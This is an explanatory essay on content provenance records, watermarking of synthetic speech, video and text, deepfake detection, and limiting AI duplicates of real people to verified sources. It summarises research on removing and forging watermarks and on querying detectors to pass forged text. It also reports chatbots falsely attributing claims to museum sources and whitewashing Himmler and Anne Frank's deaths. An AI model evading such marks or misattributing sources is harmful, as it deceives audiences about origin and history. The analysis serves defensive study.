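People can use a signed record to deceive others without breaking its security. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an AI model and watermarked each one as synthetic. They then signed copies of the images with two different records. One listed a generative model as the image's creator. The other listed a photo-editing program, described the action as "edited" and left out the field for AI origin.

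Both records passed the cryptographic checks on all 500 images. When the researchers submitted an example to a public checking site run by Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, the site listed the image with the misleading record as edited by a human and didn't mention AI. The site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate, but a record signed by an approved editing program would not trigger that warning.

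Checking the record and the watermark together solved the problem in this experiment. The check flags any image that has an AI watermark but a valid record that doesn't mention AI. It correctly classified all 3,500 test files, including 2,000 with misleading records, some of which the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The experiment covered only still images and one robust watermark, which nobody tried to remove. The check can't detect a misleading record if the image has no watermark.

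Young and colleagues describe the reverse trick. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, and the tool signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. If a platform shortens that record to "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss a real event. Someone could discredit a genuine video of the senator admitting a mistake in the same way, by using AI to remove a pen from her desk.

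They propose showing viewers the original image and marking the area that changed. This would help with the pen, because anyone could see that the edit was irrelevant. It would be less useful for a ten-minute interview in which AI had replaced three spoken words.

### Tying a record to a named person

C2PA's core standard leaves out people's identities, partly to protect privacy. It refers users to extensions such as the Creator Assertions Working Group's identity assertion, which lets a person or organisation vouch for statements in a record. If the senator used it to vouch for the interview, viewers would have evidence that she, or someone with access to her credentials, had endorsed that particular file. This would be stronger evidence than a caption reading "approved by the senator", which anyone can type.

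But the name in a record might not be that of the person imitated. A producer could add her own name to show that she made the interview, and viewers would learn nothing from it about the senator's wishes. A record for a duplicate should therefore identify the person who made the file and the person it imitates separately, and state what each of them approved.

*Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) mentions a proposal by Awan and Collomosse to support claims about likeness with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that something is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that a face in a video closely matches a stored numerical profile of a person's face, without publishing the profile. This might help establish whom the video depicts. It would not show that she was in front of the camera, since a good duplicate should match too. Nor would a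 match show that she gave permission, and Ren found that AI systems sometimes mistake a provenance record for permission.

Names in records can also endanger people. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. If she later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, the record might expose her. The World Privacy Forum notes that some users of the standard want work always to identify its creator, while other creators don't want to be identified. Leaving the choice to the creator protects the filmmaker, but it also lets the maker of a malicious duplicate stay anonymous.

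### Signing genuine recordings instead

One strategy is to sign genuine recordings and let audiences be suspicious of the rest. Someone who makes a duplicate to deceive people won't label it as one, but the senator has good reason to sign her real speeches. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift toward this approach and consider "certifying reality itself" a priority.

Cameras that create signed records already exist. Leica released the first consumer camera with built-in C2PA records in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A year later, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for signed video, as PetaPixel reported in *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024).

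How suspicious an unsigned clip should make people depends on how many genuine clips keep their records. Let f be the share of clips that are fake and r the share of genuine clips that still have a record. If no fake has an acceptable record, then

P(fake | no record) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r))

Suppose 10% of the clips of the senator in circulation are fake. If only 20% of the genuine ones keep their records, a clip without a record has a 12% chance of being fake, barely above the 10% for all clips. If 90% keep them, the chance is 53%. As long as platforms remove most records, viewers can learn something from finding one but almost nothing from its absence.

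Signatures from cameras are also less trustworthy than those from data centres, because owners can tamper with their cameras. Young and colleagues think that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records, and recommend keeping the signing key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. An insecure signature, as in the Nikon case, is arguably worse than none, because people have more reason to believe a fake that a camera appears to have certified.

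Signed records can also disadvantage people who can't sign their recordings. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) imagines platforms giving priority to media with a verified origin. A witness who films police violence on an old phone would then lose out, and officials could dismiss her video because it had no signed record. C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier system, but it can't control how platforms or audiences treat unsigned media.

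Signed records work best when people know which signature to expect and can get the original file. If a platform had removed the record from a clip of the senator's speech, a newsroom could still ask the senator's office for its signed copy.

Authorised duplicates complicate this, because the senator's office may also want to sign interviews with her duplicate. Its signature would then appear on both speeches she gave and answers a model generated. The records could state which files came from AI, but a viewer who saw only a tick beside the office's name could reasonably assume that the senator had spoken.

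## Watermarks in synthetic speech, video and text

Unlike a signed record, a watermark is part of the sound, picture or wording itself, so people who copy the content usually copy the watermark too. But it holds much less information. AudioSeal, a speech watermark from Meta, can carry a 16-bit code, which allows 65,536 different values. Some watermarks carry no code and can only be detected as present or absent.

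Passive detectors are classifiers that learn to tell real recordings from synthetic ones by the traces that synthesis leaves, such as slight distortions in the sound. They don't need records or watermarks, so they can work on a duplicate whose maker did not cooperate. But the traces fade as generators improve. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for developing AudioSeal.

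Like a signed record, a watermark doesn't show that the person agreed to be duplicated. If an actress licenses a duplicate of her voice through a voice-cloning company, and a fraudster clones her voice with the same company's tool, both recordings will have the company's watermark.

### Training a speech watermark

AudioSeal uses two neural networks. The generator takes a recording, s, and computes a faint extra sound, δ. The software adds the two together to make the marked recording, m:

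m = s + δ

The detector takes any recording and estimates, at 16,000 points in each second of sound, how likely the watermark is to be present.

San Roman and colleagues trained the networks together on one-second clips of speech. After the generator marked a clip, the training software replaced random stretches of it with silence, other speech or the unmarked original. It then altered the clip, for example by adding noise, and the detector had to find the stretches that were still marked. Training adjusted both networks to make detection more accurate and the added sound harder to hear. People tend not to notice a quiet sound when a louder one is in the same pitch range at the same time, so the generator learned to put the mark where the speech would cover it.

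The detector can also find a short synthetic passage in a longer recording. When one second of a ten-second clip had the mark, the stretch it flagged overlapped almost perfectly with the marked second (a score of 0.99 out of 1). This could help locate the changes in an interview where AI has replaced three of the senator's words, provided that the tool that generated the new words marked them.

A provider could use the 16-bit code to identify which duplicate is speaking. San Roman and colleagues tested a similar use, matching five-second clips to versions of a model under a range of edits. With 10,000 possible versions, AudioSeal detected the mark and identified the right version 56% of the time. When it detected a mark, it identified the wrong version about 12% of the time. A provider with thousands of duplicates would therefore sometimes attribute a clip to the wrong one.

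### Marking text through word choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several reasonable candidates for each. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use this freedom to hide a signal. Before each choice, software uses the previous token, often together with a secret key, to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount.

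Where several tokens would do, the model now picks a green one more often. Where only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still picks that one. Readers see ordinary text, but anyone who can recreate the lists can count the green tokens and calculate

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the text's green count exceeds what chance would produce. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

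Suppose a griefbot's provider sets γ at 0.5, and 68% of the words it writes are green. If we count each word as one token, a 25-word reply has 17 green words where chance would give 12.5, so z is 1.8. A 200-word reply has 136 instead of 100, so z is 5.1. The watermark is equally strong in both, but only the longer reply passes the test, which requires a z of 4. At this strength, a reply needs about 124 words to pass, and most chat messages are much shorter.

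A checker could combine several messages from the same conversation, but would have to know that the griefbot wrote all of them. Google DeepMind says that SynthID, the watermark Google uses in its own products, works on as few as three sentences and becomes more accurate with longer text.

Predictable text is hard to watermark, however long it is. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey, describes factual answers and computer code as fundamentally unwatermarkable. The same applies to quotations, because changing a word to a green one would make the quotation wrong. If a duplicate of a painter mixes passages from her letters with sentences it generates, most of the watermark signal will be in the generated sentences.

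### Who can run the detector

A public detector lets a newsroom check a clip itself, but it also lets someone trying to remove the watermark test each attempt. San Roman and colleagues found that an attacker with a copy of AudioSeal's detector could increase detection errors by around 80% while keeping audio quality high. Attackers without a copy had to damage the sound much more. The researchers advise publishing the training code but keeping the detector's weights (the numbers produced by training) secret.

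AudioSeal's weights are available under an open licence, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). A company that wants a secret detector therefore has to train its own version.

Keeping a watermark's key secret makes it harder for honest users to check a message. A widow who wants to know whether a griefbot wrote a message might have to send it to the company that runs the griefbot and trust the company's result. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text watermark that avoids both problems. The widow's software scrambles the message before sending it, and the company returns values calculated with its secret key, along with a proof that it used the right key. Her software then tallies the values to check for the watermark. The company can refuse to answer, but her software would detect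 a false answer.

### Compression, phone lines and loudspeakers

Most duplicates are compressed before they reach people. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested several audio watermarks on 46 clips, 40 of them speech. After ordinary MP3 compression, a checker could still read 99.7% of the bits in the code embedded by AudioSeal, one of those watermarks.

In another test, which reduced the audio to roughly the quality of an old telephone line, the standard version of AudioSeal kept 99.9% of its watermark bits, but the version for live streaming kept 50.5%, no better than guessing. A company whose duplicate answers phone calls might well choose the streaming version because the duplicate speaks live, and lose the watermark on every call.

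Neural codecs remove watermarks more often than MP3 and AAC compression do because they rebuild the sound from a compact description. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detector found the mark in every clip after MP3 and AAC compression, in 55% to 91% of clips after one neural codec, depending on the quality setting, and in none after another. The detector for DeltaMark, the paper's own watermark, found the mark in at least 96.5% of clips after the first neural codec but in only 6.9% after the second.

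Watermark scores are hard to compare across papers because developers usually choose their own comparisons. San Roman and colleagues reported 98% accuracy for AudioSeal after the audio passed through the neural codec EnCodec. *CRAW* (2026), which introduces a rival watermark, reports scores after EnCodec of 0.15 for AudioSeal and 0.987 for its own watermark, though the two papers may not be measuring the same thing.

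Playing a recording aloud and re-recording it can also damage its watermark. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) played marked clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. At half a metre, only two of nine watermarks kept most of their code. At 2.5 metres or more, most codes were read with less than 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. These figures are rough because the test used only five clips per watermark, but a voice message played on one phone and recorded on another could easily lose its mark.

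*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four video watermarks on clips from three AI generators. Detectors made almost no errors on untouched clips and still worked well when clips were blurred or missing frames. Compression was more of a problem, and when it was heavy, detectors missed more clips whichever of the four watermarks was used.

Kazempourradi and colleagues found something similar with two newer video watermarks. After ordinary compression, each kept more than 98% of its bits on average but fell below 95% on one of the six test clips. Making the marks stronger solved this but lowered picture quality, which for one of them fell from 95.5 to 86 out of 100 on a standard measure.

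Text watermarks work well if nobody rewrites the text. Luan and colleagues detected the VOW watermark in 93.6% of marked 100-token texts and 99.4% of marked 200-token texts. The detector wrongly flagged only 6 of a million unmarked texts. The watermark slightly reduced a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 81.1% to 78.0%.

Replacing 30% of the main words with synonyms left most of the longer texts detectable. But after another language model reworded them, the test detected fewer than 10% of them, even with a looser threshold meant to allow one false alarm in a hundred. None of the other watermarks remained reliable either. An employee who asks a chatbot to polish a draft written by her AI duplicate could unknowingly remove the watermark.

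### Removal, forgery and the limits of watermarks

People can also remove a mark on purpose. Wen and colleagues tested their nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion, and none withstood them all. One simple kind of edit defeated all nine while leaving the audio quality high.

Forgery means adding a watermark to genuine material. If someone added a generator's watermark to a real recording of the senator admitting a mistake, a checking tool would report that AI had made the recording. With full access to the detectors, Jiang and colleagues could both remove and forge each of the three video watermarks they tested this way, and forging took smaller changes. They think this is because developers train watermarks to resist removal but largely ignore forgery. Ordinary editing almost never produced a false watermark.

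Even an honestly run checking service can help a forger. Luan and colleagues showed that someone who can freely query a text detector can use its answers to assemble a text that passes. The method succeeded in all 1,000 attempts against each of two watermarks and in 902 of 1,000 against a third. A provider could limit queries, but that would also limit legitimate checks.

Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to forge, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. A mark that survives small edits will also survive small edits that change the meaning. Someone could delete the word "not" from an answer by the senator's duplicate, and the detector would still attribute the altered text to the duplicate's model.

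Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the content significantly worse. The assumptions are that the attacker can tell whether an output is still good, and can make small random changes that often keep it good and eventually lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

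A detector that rarely flags unmarked material can flag only a small part of all the high-quality outputs. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a marked output, and rejects any that lower its quality, will therefore probably end up with one that the detector doesn't flag. This works even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermark he is removing.

The second assumption fails if a question has only one good answer, but then that answer can't carry a watermark either. A better objection is that the attacker in the proof accepts any output of equal quality, even if its meaning differs. This would suit a student who needs an essay, but not someone who wants a duplicate to make a particular promise. The objection is weaker for speech, because people can say the same words in many ways, so an attacker could presumably change the sound and keep the words.

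*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that robust watermarking "cannot be sustained indefinitely". Zhang and colleagues note that weaker watermarks can still make misuse more expensive and identify material that people copy without changing it. Many people who share a duplicate's video have no reason to attack its watermark, so a weak one may be enough in those cases.

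### Large providers and downloadable models

Google has shown that a provider can watermark output on a huge scale. It had marked about 10 billion items by May 2025, according to PPC Land, and more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio a year later, according to InfoQ (2026). Computing costs are unlikely to be an obstacle. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that watermarking with AudioSeal costs about $5 per 1,000 hours of audio. At that rate, marking 60,000 years of audio would cost about $2.6 million.

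These totals don't measure how often a detector finds the mark after people edit and share the files. Some hidden marks survived in the September 2026 audit of social media platforms, which is encouraging.

Watermarks have also become easier to check. People can upload an image, video or audio clip to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made or altered it, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Search and Chrome can also check for the watermark. If the tool finds nothing, another company's system may still have made the file. This should happen less often as more companies adopt the same watermark. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and Kakao would add SynthID to their models, as Nvidia had already done.

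A positive result also needs interpreting. PPC Land reports that SynthID marks a video's audio and images separately, so a check can find a watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the images. That result would be correct for a genuine video with a few synthetic sentences added. Google's live translation tool also marks the speech it produces, so a listener who checked a translated call would learn that the voice was synthetic, even though a person had chosen what to say.

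Voice models that anyone can download are a bigger gap. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) notes that one such model, Chatterbox, adds a watermark called Perth by default. But whoever runs a model on their own computer controls whether it adds the mark, and a fraudster can choose a model that never had one. Wen and colleagues point out that marking at the source works only if every generative model adds a mark, which they think may not be practical. The EU now requires providers to mark synthetic speech, but providers can't add a watermark to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

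### A million clips

Suppose people upload a million clips to a platform, and 1% of them are duplicates. Half of these came from tools that add a watermark. The platform's detector finds 95% of the marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine clips. These figures are invented, but they show where the errors come from:

| Type of clip | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate with a watermark | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
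| Duplicate without a watermark | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | 990,000 | 990 | 989,010 |

(The detector would also flag about five of the unmarked duplicates by accident, which the table ignores.)

The platform gets 4,750 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 83% of the flagged clips are duplicates. It misses 5,250 duplicates. A clip without a flag has about a 0.5% chance of being a duplicate, compared with 1% before the check, so a viewer should not treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a clip is genuine.

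For this platform, wider adoption of watermarks would help far more than a more robust watermark. A perfect detector would find only 250 more duplicates. If the makers of the other tools added watermarks, the platform could find up to 4,750 more at the same detection rate.

The false-alarm rate also matters. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, Perth's detector wrongly found a watermark in 4.3% of unmarked audio. At that rate, the platform would wrongly flag more than 42,000 genuine clips. AudioSeal's detector produced no false alarms, but the researchers calculate that they would need 3,688 unmarked clips with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and they had 46. San Roman and colleagues point out that even a 0.1% rate would mean a million false alarms a day on a platform that handles a billion clips a day.

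### Looking for traces of synthesis

A platform could run a passive detector on clips that have no watermark. Researchers usually evaluate these detectors by their equal error rate. A detector gives each clip a score, and the equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real clips it flags.

The company Neural Defend reports in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) that its detector had an equal error rate of 0.14% on a standard test of more than 680,000 recordings. If this rate held on the platform, the detector would find nearly all of the 5,250 missed duplicates and wrongly flag about 1,400 genuine clips.

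Detectors can do much worse on recordings from everyday life. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), from the same company, cites a test on social media deepfakes in 14 languages, in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, where guessing would give 50%. It also cites a test on audio that circulated in 2024, in which the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) mentions that audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes point to the same gap between laboratory and everyday performance.

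If a detector with 89% accuracy made mistakes equally often on real and fake clips, it would find about 4,700 of the platform's missed duplicates but wrongly flag about 109,000 genuine clips. That might be acceptable for choosing clips for a person to review, but not for labelling them automatically.

Some false alarms are predictable, such as those for real speech that software has enhanced. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector classified 82% of such speech as fake. If a museum cleaned up an old tape of a painter's voice, a platform could label it as synthetic.

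More varied training data can help detectors recognize synthetic speech. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested detectors on speech from nine commercial services. For one of them, MiniMax, better-chosen training data raised the share of synthetic clips detected from 76% to 92%.

Watermarks can interfere with this training. If most of the fakes in the training data have a watermark, a detector may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the synthesis. *The Watermark Shortcut* argues that marking can sabotage audio detectors. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested for a similar problem with visible marks on video. Their 6,500 videos included AI-generated ones with their marks removed and genuine ones with false marks added. They conclude that developers should take watermarks into account when they train and test detectors. A detector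 that had learned this shortcut would do worst on duplicates without a watermark, which a watermark check has already missed.

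## Limiting a duplicate to verified sources

Even if a museum labeled its duplicate of a painter, signed every recording and watermarked the voice, the duplicate could still tell visitors things the painter never said. Some deployers try to prevent this by limiting the material the duplicate can draw on. Whether this works depends on what they have verified and how freely the software can use that material.

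### Three meanings of "verified"

People who call a source verified may mean that it is authentic, that someone has approved its use, or that its content is accurate. Suppose a Holocaust survivor recalls in a filmed interview that she reached a camp in March, but the transport list shows that she arrived in May. The recording is authentic and she approved its use, but the date is wrong. Her diary might be authentic and accurate, but she may have asked her family to keep it private. A biography might be accurate and approved, but it is written in the biographer's words rather than hers.

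A verified source is authentic and approved, but it can still contain an honest mistake. Archivists deliberately accept such mistakes in testimony. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point to a long-standing commitment not to alter what a survivor said. If a survivor said March when the event happened in May, and the duplicate silently corrected the month, visitors would hear a date that the survivor never gave. A museum can put the correction in a caption instead.

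Checkers sometimes reject claims that the person knows are true. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes an audit of an AI-written book about Renze's own life. The audit flagged some claims about her education as false until she confirmed they were true.

Transcribing authentic documents can also introduce errors. At the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, an exhibit called Talk to TR has a life-sized duplicate of the president that answers visitors aloud. It draws on a collection of about 300,000 records, which a language model transcribed from scanned pages. Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026) tested that model in *The Living Library* and found roughly one error for every ten words. Handwriting was the hardest to transcribe.

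The library's archivists can correct or withdraw a transcription, but new records enter the search index before anyone has reviewed them. The paper describes the duplicate's own material as a subset that curators have reviewed, but it also states that unreviewed records are available to the systems that search the index. It is therefore unclear how much of what the duplicate uses has been checked by a person.

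### Four designs, from least to most freedom

The strictest design answers questions with recorded clips of the real person, as Dimensions in Testimony does with filmed Holocaust survivors. Every word, pause and facial expression comes from the recording, so a language model cannot add anything from its general knowledge. But software still chooses which clip to play. David Traum, one of the system's developers, says in March of the Living's *The virtual Holocaust survivor* that everything comes directly from the survivor Pinchas Gutter, though he may sometimes seem to be answering a somewhat different question.

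A mismatched clip can seriously misrepresent a survivor in her own voice. For example, a visitor might ask whether she wanted revenge, and the software might play "Yes, every day", which she said about missing her mother. When no clip fits, the software can play a default clip. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe one in which Eva Kor asks the visitor to rephrase the question or says that she has no comment.

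A second design finds relevant passages in a closed archive and shows them or reads them aloud, word for word. This suits people who left letters but no recordings. A simple text search can confirm that every quoted sentence is in the archive. General knowledge can still influence which passage the software picks, where the quotation starts and stops, and any linking sentence that a language model adds.

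In retrieval with free wording, the language model writes its own answer from the retrieved passages. This controls the text the model receives just before it answers, but the model can still fill gaps with what it learned in training.

Talk to TR shows how this happens. When a visitor asks about something modern, one model picks a comparable theme from Roosevelt's time and one of 108 curated stories, and comes up with a search query. The software retrieves letters and book excerpts, and another model answers in Roosevelt's manner. In the paper's example, a visitor asks about social media. The software retrieves passages about Roosevelt using the presidency as a "bully pulpit", and the duplicate replies that "the newspapers were my bully pulpit". The phrase is Roosevelt's, but the duplicate applies it to newspapers instead of the presidency. The reply also sounds like approval of social media,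 which Roosevelt had no opinion about.

The model also determines whether to search the archive before answering. Wang and colleagues accept that it may sometimes fail to search when it should, in which case the restriction has no effect on that answer.

The choice of passages matters too. *AI Founding Fathers* (2025) describes a system that tags each text with its author, so a question for Alexander Hamilton retrieves only his own writings. Wellyanto and colleagues instead stored whole stretches of conversation, so a friend's opinion could reach the model alongside Wellyanto's. Filtering by author would prevent this but would remove context that some messages need, such as the question answered by "Absolutely not".

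Sometimes a language model has written part of the archive. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025), in *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, used language models to turn van Gogh's letters and biography into 1,774 first-person memories that included thoughts and emotions. Their system did about as well as ordinary retrieval when using GPT-4 and better when using two older models. But an answer could match one of these memories and still contain a feeling that van Gogh never described.

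The least restrictive design is fine-tuning on a curated body of text, as with DigiDan. The builder controls only the further training, so the model keeps whatever it learned earlier, and its answers can't be traced to particular passages. Training a model on the curated text alone wouldn't work, because there is too little of it. Renze's published writing and talks come to about 353,000 words, which is a lot for one person but far too little to teach a model to write fluently.

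General knowledge can make a duplicate more accurate but less faithful to the person. Suppose someone asks a duplicate of a doctor who died in 1850 what causes malaria. The doctor would probably have blamed bad air, but the base model has learned that mosquitoes spread it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests whether imitating a historical figure changes what a model internally treats as true, using statements of this kind that are now known to be false but that the figure probably believed.

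### One question, four answers

Suppose the painter gave up teaching in 1961 to paint full time. When a film-maker asked her why, she said, "The timetable was killing my painting." A year after leaving, she wrote to her sister, "I miss the students, but not the timetable." She left nothing else on the subject. A visitor asks her duplicate, "Did you ever regret giving up teaching?" The four designs might answer like this:

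| Design | Possible answer | How much is hers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clips | "The timetable was killing my painting." | All of it, but she was explaining why she left |
| Quotation from a closed archive | "I miss the students, but not the timetable." | All of it, but it shows her feelings in 1962 only |
| Retrieval with free wording | "I missed my students, but I never regretted it." | The first half; the model guessed the rest |
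| Fine-tuning | "Every September. I'd walk past the school, smell the chalk and paint badly all day." | Perhaps the manner; the model made up the scene |

The fine-tuned answer is the liveliest, and a visitor would probably remember it. The error in the free-wording answer may be harder to catch, because the letter supports half of what it says. The quotation is the most useful if the visitor can see its date. She never said whether she regretted her decision, so a visitor can't find that out from any of the designs.

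### Does grounding reduce invention?

Grounding means giving a model sources to answer from. Renze's audit offers unusually direct evidence of how much it helps. In 2025 she used several language models to draft a book of 366 short first-person entries, each built around an anecdote about her life. The models had a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her archive. When an AI auditor later compared the entries with her memoirs and other records, it could confirm the central scene in only 12. The records contradicted 19, and the rest were unproven. The invented details included children and ocean voyages.

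Renze then repeated the task for 60 of the days with two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The raters could not confirm any of the scenes that either model produced without her archive. When GPT-5.4 also received relevant excerpts from the archive, with an instruction to use only corroborated material and to admit when it did not know, the raters confirmed 10 of its 60 scenes. The share that failed the check fell from 100% to 83.3% (95% confidence interval 72.0% to 90.7%).

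That improvement is real but small. The figures come from one person's life, and AI raters made the judgements. An unconfirmed scene may also be true, since nobody writes everything down. The task encouraged invention, because each entry needed an anecdote to suit its quotation, whether or not the archive contained one. A duplicate that can decline a question might do much better.

Grounding may also make the remaining inventions more convincing. The raters put 26 of the 60 grounded entries in a category for real people or settings in an invented scene, compared with one of GPT-5.4's ungrounded entries. They often disagreed about where the category begins, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because an archive supplies real names and places that a model can build on.

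In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) report an experiment at the Worker's Museum in Copenhagen. They had ChatGPT play three striking workers, using the museum's historical material, and ten people asked the workers 108 questions. Engstrøm and Løvlie found no factual errors, but ChatGPT departed from its instructions in 10 cases, and in several sessions it attributed information to the museum's sources that wasn't in them. In a second round, with two new characters, it departed from its instructions in 5 of 38 answers.

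The pilot had no version without sources, so it can't show that grounding prevented errors. The workers were also invented characters, so nobody could check claims about their personal lives. But the false attributions are worrying, because a visitor who is told that something comes from the museum's sources has less reason to check it.

### The Himmler and Anne Frank chatbots

In January 2023 the software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures Chat, an app for talking to more than 20,000 people from history. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* reports that the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, asked about his legacy, replied that "my actions went much further than I intended" and expressed regret. The app's version of Henry Ford attributed his reputation as an antisemite to "a few isolated incidents".

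The app used GPT-3, which was almost certainly trained on text about Himmler. Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that the figures seemed to have "hired the same PR consultants". If the duplicates of Ford and Himmler become evasive in the same way, the cause is more likely to be the model or its instructions than a lack of information about either man.

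Better sources would probably still have helped. In a speech to SS officers at Posen in October 1943, Himmler spoke openly and proudly of exterminating the Jews. A duplicate that could only quote him could not have expressed regret unless he had done so somewhere in the archive. If the duplicate could choose its own words, it might still express regret he never voiced. A question about his legacy calls for looking back on the war, and if no passage in the archive did that, the model would have to make up an answer.

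Limiting a duplicate of Himmler to his own words would not make it safe. In April 1945 he told Norbert Masur, a representative of the World Jewish Congress, that the camps had built crematoria because of epidemics. That was a lie, and a duplicate that repeated it without comment would be spreading Holocaust denial from an authentic source. A museum would need a historian to correct such claims from outside the character, however good the archive.

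SchoolAI, which makes AI tools for teachers, created the Anne Frank chatbot. Futurism reports that the historian Henrik Schönemann found it steering away from the Nazis' responsibility for her death and towards positive lessons. The chatbot seemed to Futurism to have been trained to do this. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) instead attributes the behaviour to the company's own instructions, which told the chatbot to keep answers short, stay in character and focus on the theme of a lesson. As a result, it gave incomplete answers to questions such as "Who killed you?"

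Both explanations may be right, since the instructions could have brought out a habit the model had from training. SchoolAI's sample answers changed when it changed the instructions, which suggests that the instructions mattered, but not that they were the only cause.

More of Anne Frank's own writing would not have prevented this failure. Her diary ends on 1 August 1944, three days before her arrest, so it cannot describe her death. A chatbot limited to the diary would have had to decline the question, which in a classroom might have looked like another evasion. The answer has to come from historians, and it should not be given in the first person.

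SchoolAI's revised answer fixes the omission but introduces an extrapolation. The chatbot now states, as Anne, that she died in Bergen-Belsen, and a note in brackets names the Nazi regime. It then adds in character, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." Anne did write that people are good at heart, but she wrote it in July 1944, while she was still in hiding. The revised answer extends that belief to her deportation and death, about which she left no writing.

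### Separating quotation from extrapolation

When a duplicate extrapolates, its audience needs to know. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that it could refer to the survivor in the third person, with phrases such as "Eva mentioned" or "She believed". As a more immersive alternative, they suggest that the duplicate could use "I" when it quotes the survivor directly and give a disclaimer before anything that isn't a direct quote. In their example, Kor's duplicate explains that she did not do a particular kind of forced labour, then reports what another prisoner said about it.

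"She would have forgiven the killers in Rwanda" is as speculative as "I would forgive the killers in Rwanda". Speaking in the third person stops the duplicate from posing as Kor, but visitors may still come away with a false belief about her.

Software can enforce a rule that the duplicate says "I" only when quoting. Before the duplicate speaks a first-person sentence, the software can check that the archive contains it word for word. Disclaimers are harder to enforce because someone has to judge which sentences need one. If a language model makes that judgement, it will sometimes be wrong, as ChatGPT was about its sources in Copenhagen.

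Visitors can't hear quotation marks, so a duplicate that speaks needs another way to show which words are quoted. The museum could use the painter's cloned voice for quotations and a narrator's voice for everything else. When the visitor asked about regret, the narrator would explain that she never said whether she had any, but that she wrote to her sister a year after leaving. The painter's voice would then read, "I miss the students, but not the timetable." The visitor would learn exactly what the archive contains on the subject, and the answer would still be pleasant to listen to.

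A link to the source lets people check the date and context, but a genuine letter may not support the claim attached to it. If the painter's duplicate said "I never regretted it" with a link to the painter's letter, the claim would look well sourced, and few visitors would open the link. In a gallery, it would be better to show the relevant sentence from the letter on a screen while the duplicate speaks. The notice at Talk to TR accurately labels the persona as AI-generated but doesn't distinguish Roosevelt's own phrases from the model's.

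### Twin agents

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, propose "twin agents" that would represent the knowledge, views and style of an unavailable colleague. They treat impersonation as a failure, whereas most builders of duplicates want them to be as lifelike as possible. Under their proposal, a twin agent should be recognisably separate from the colleague and should never commit her to anything.

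Their reason is that colleagues find it hard to interpret a surprising answer. Suppose Maya's twin agent reports that she opposes delaying a product launch, and a colleague doubts it. He couldn't tell from the answer whether the agent's picture of Maya is incomplete, he doesn't know what Maya thinks, or the language model made something up.

Andersson and Elmqvist therefore want the agent to distinguish views it relays from views it infers. If it can point to a project brief in which Maya argued against a delay, the colleague can read the brief and judge for himself. If it has only inferred her view from her general caution about deadlines, it should say so and offer an easy way to ask her.

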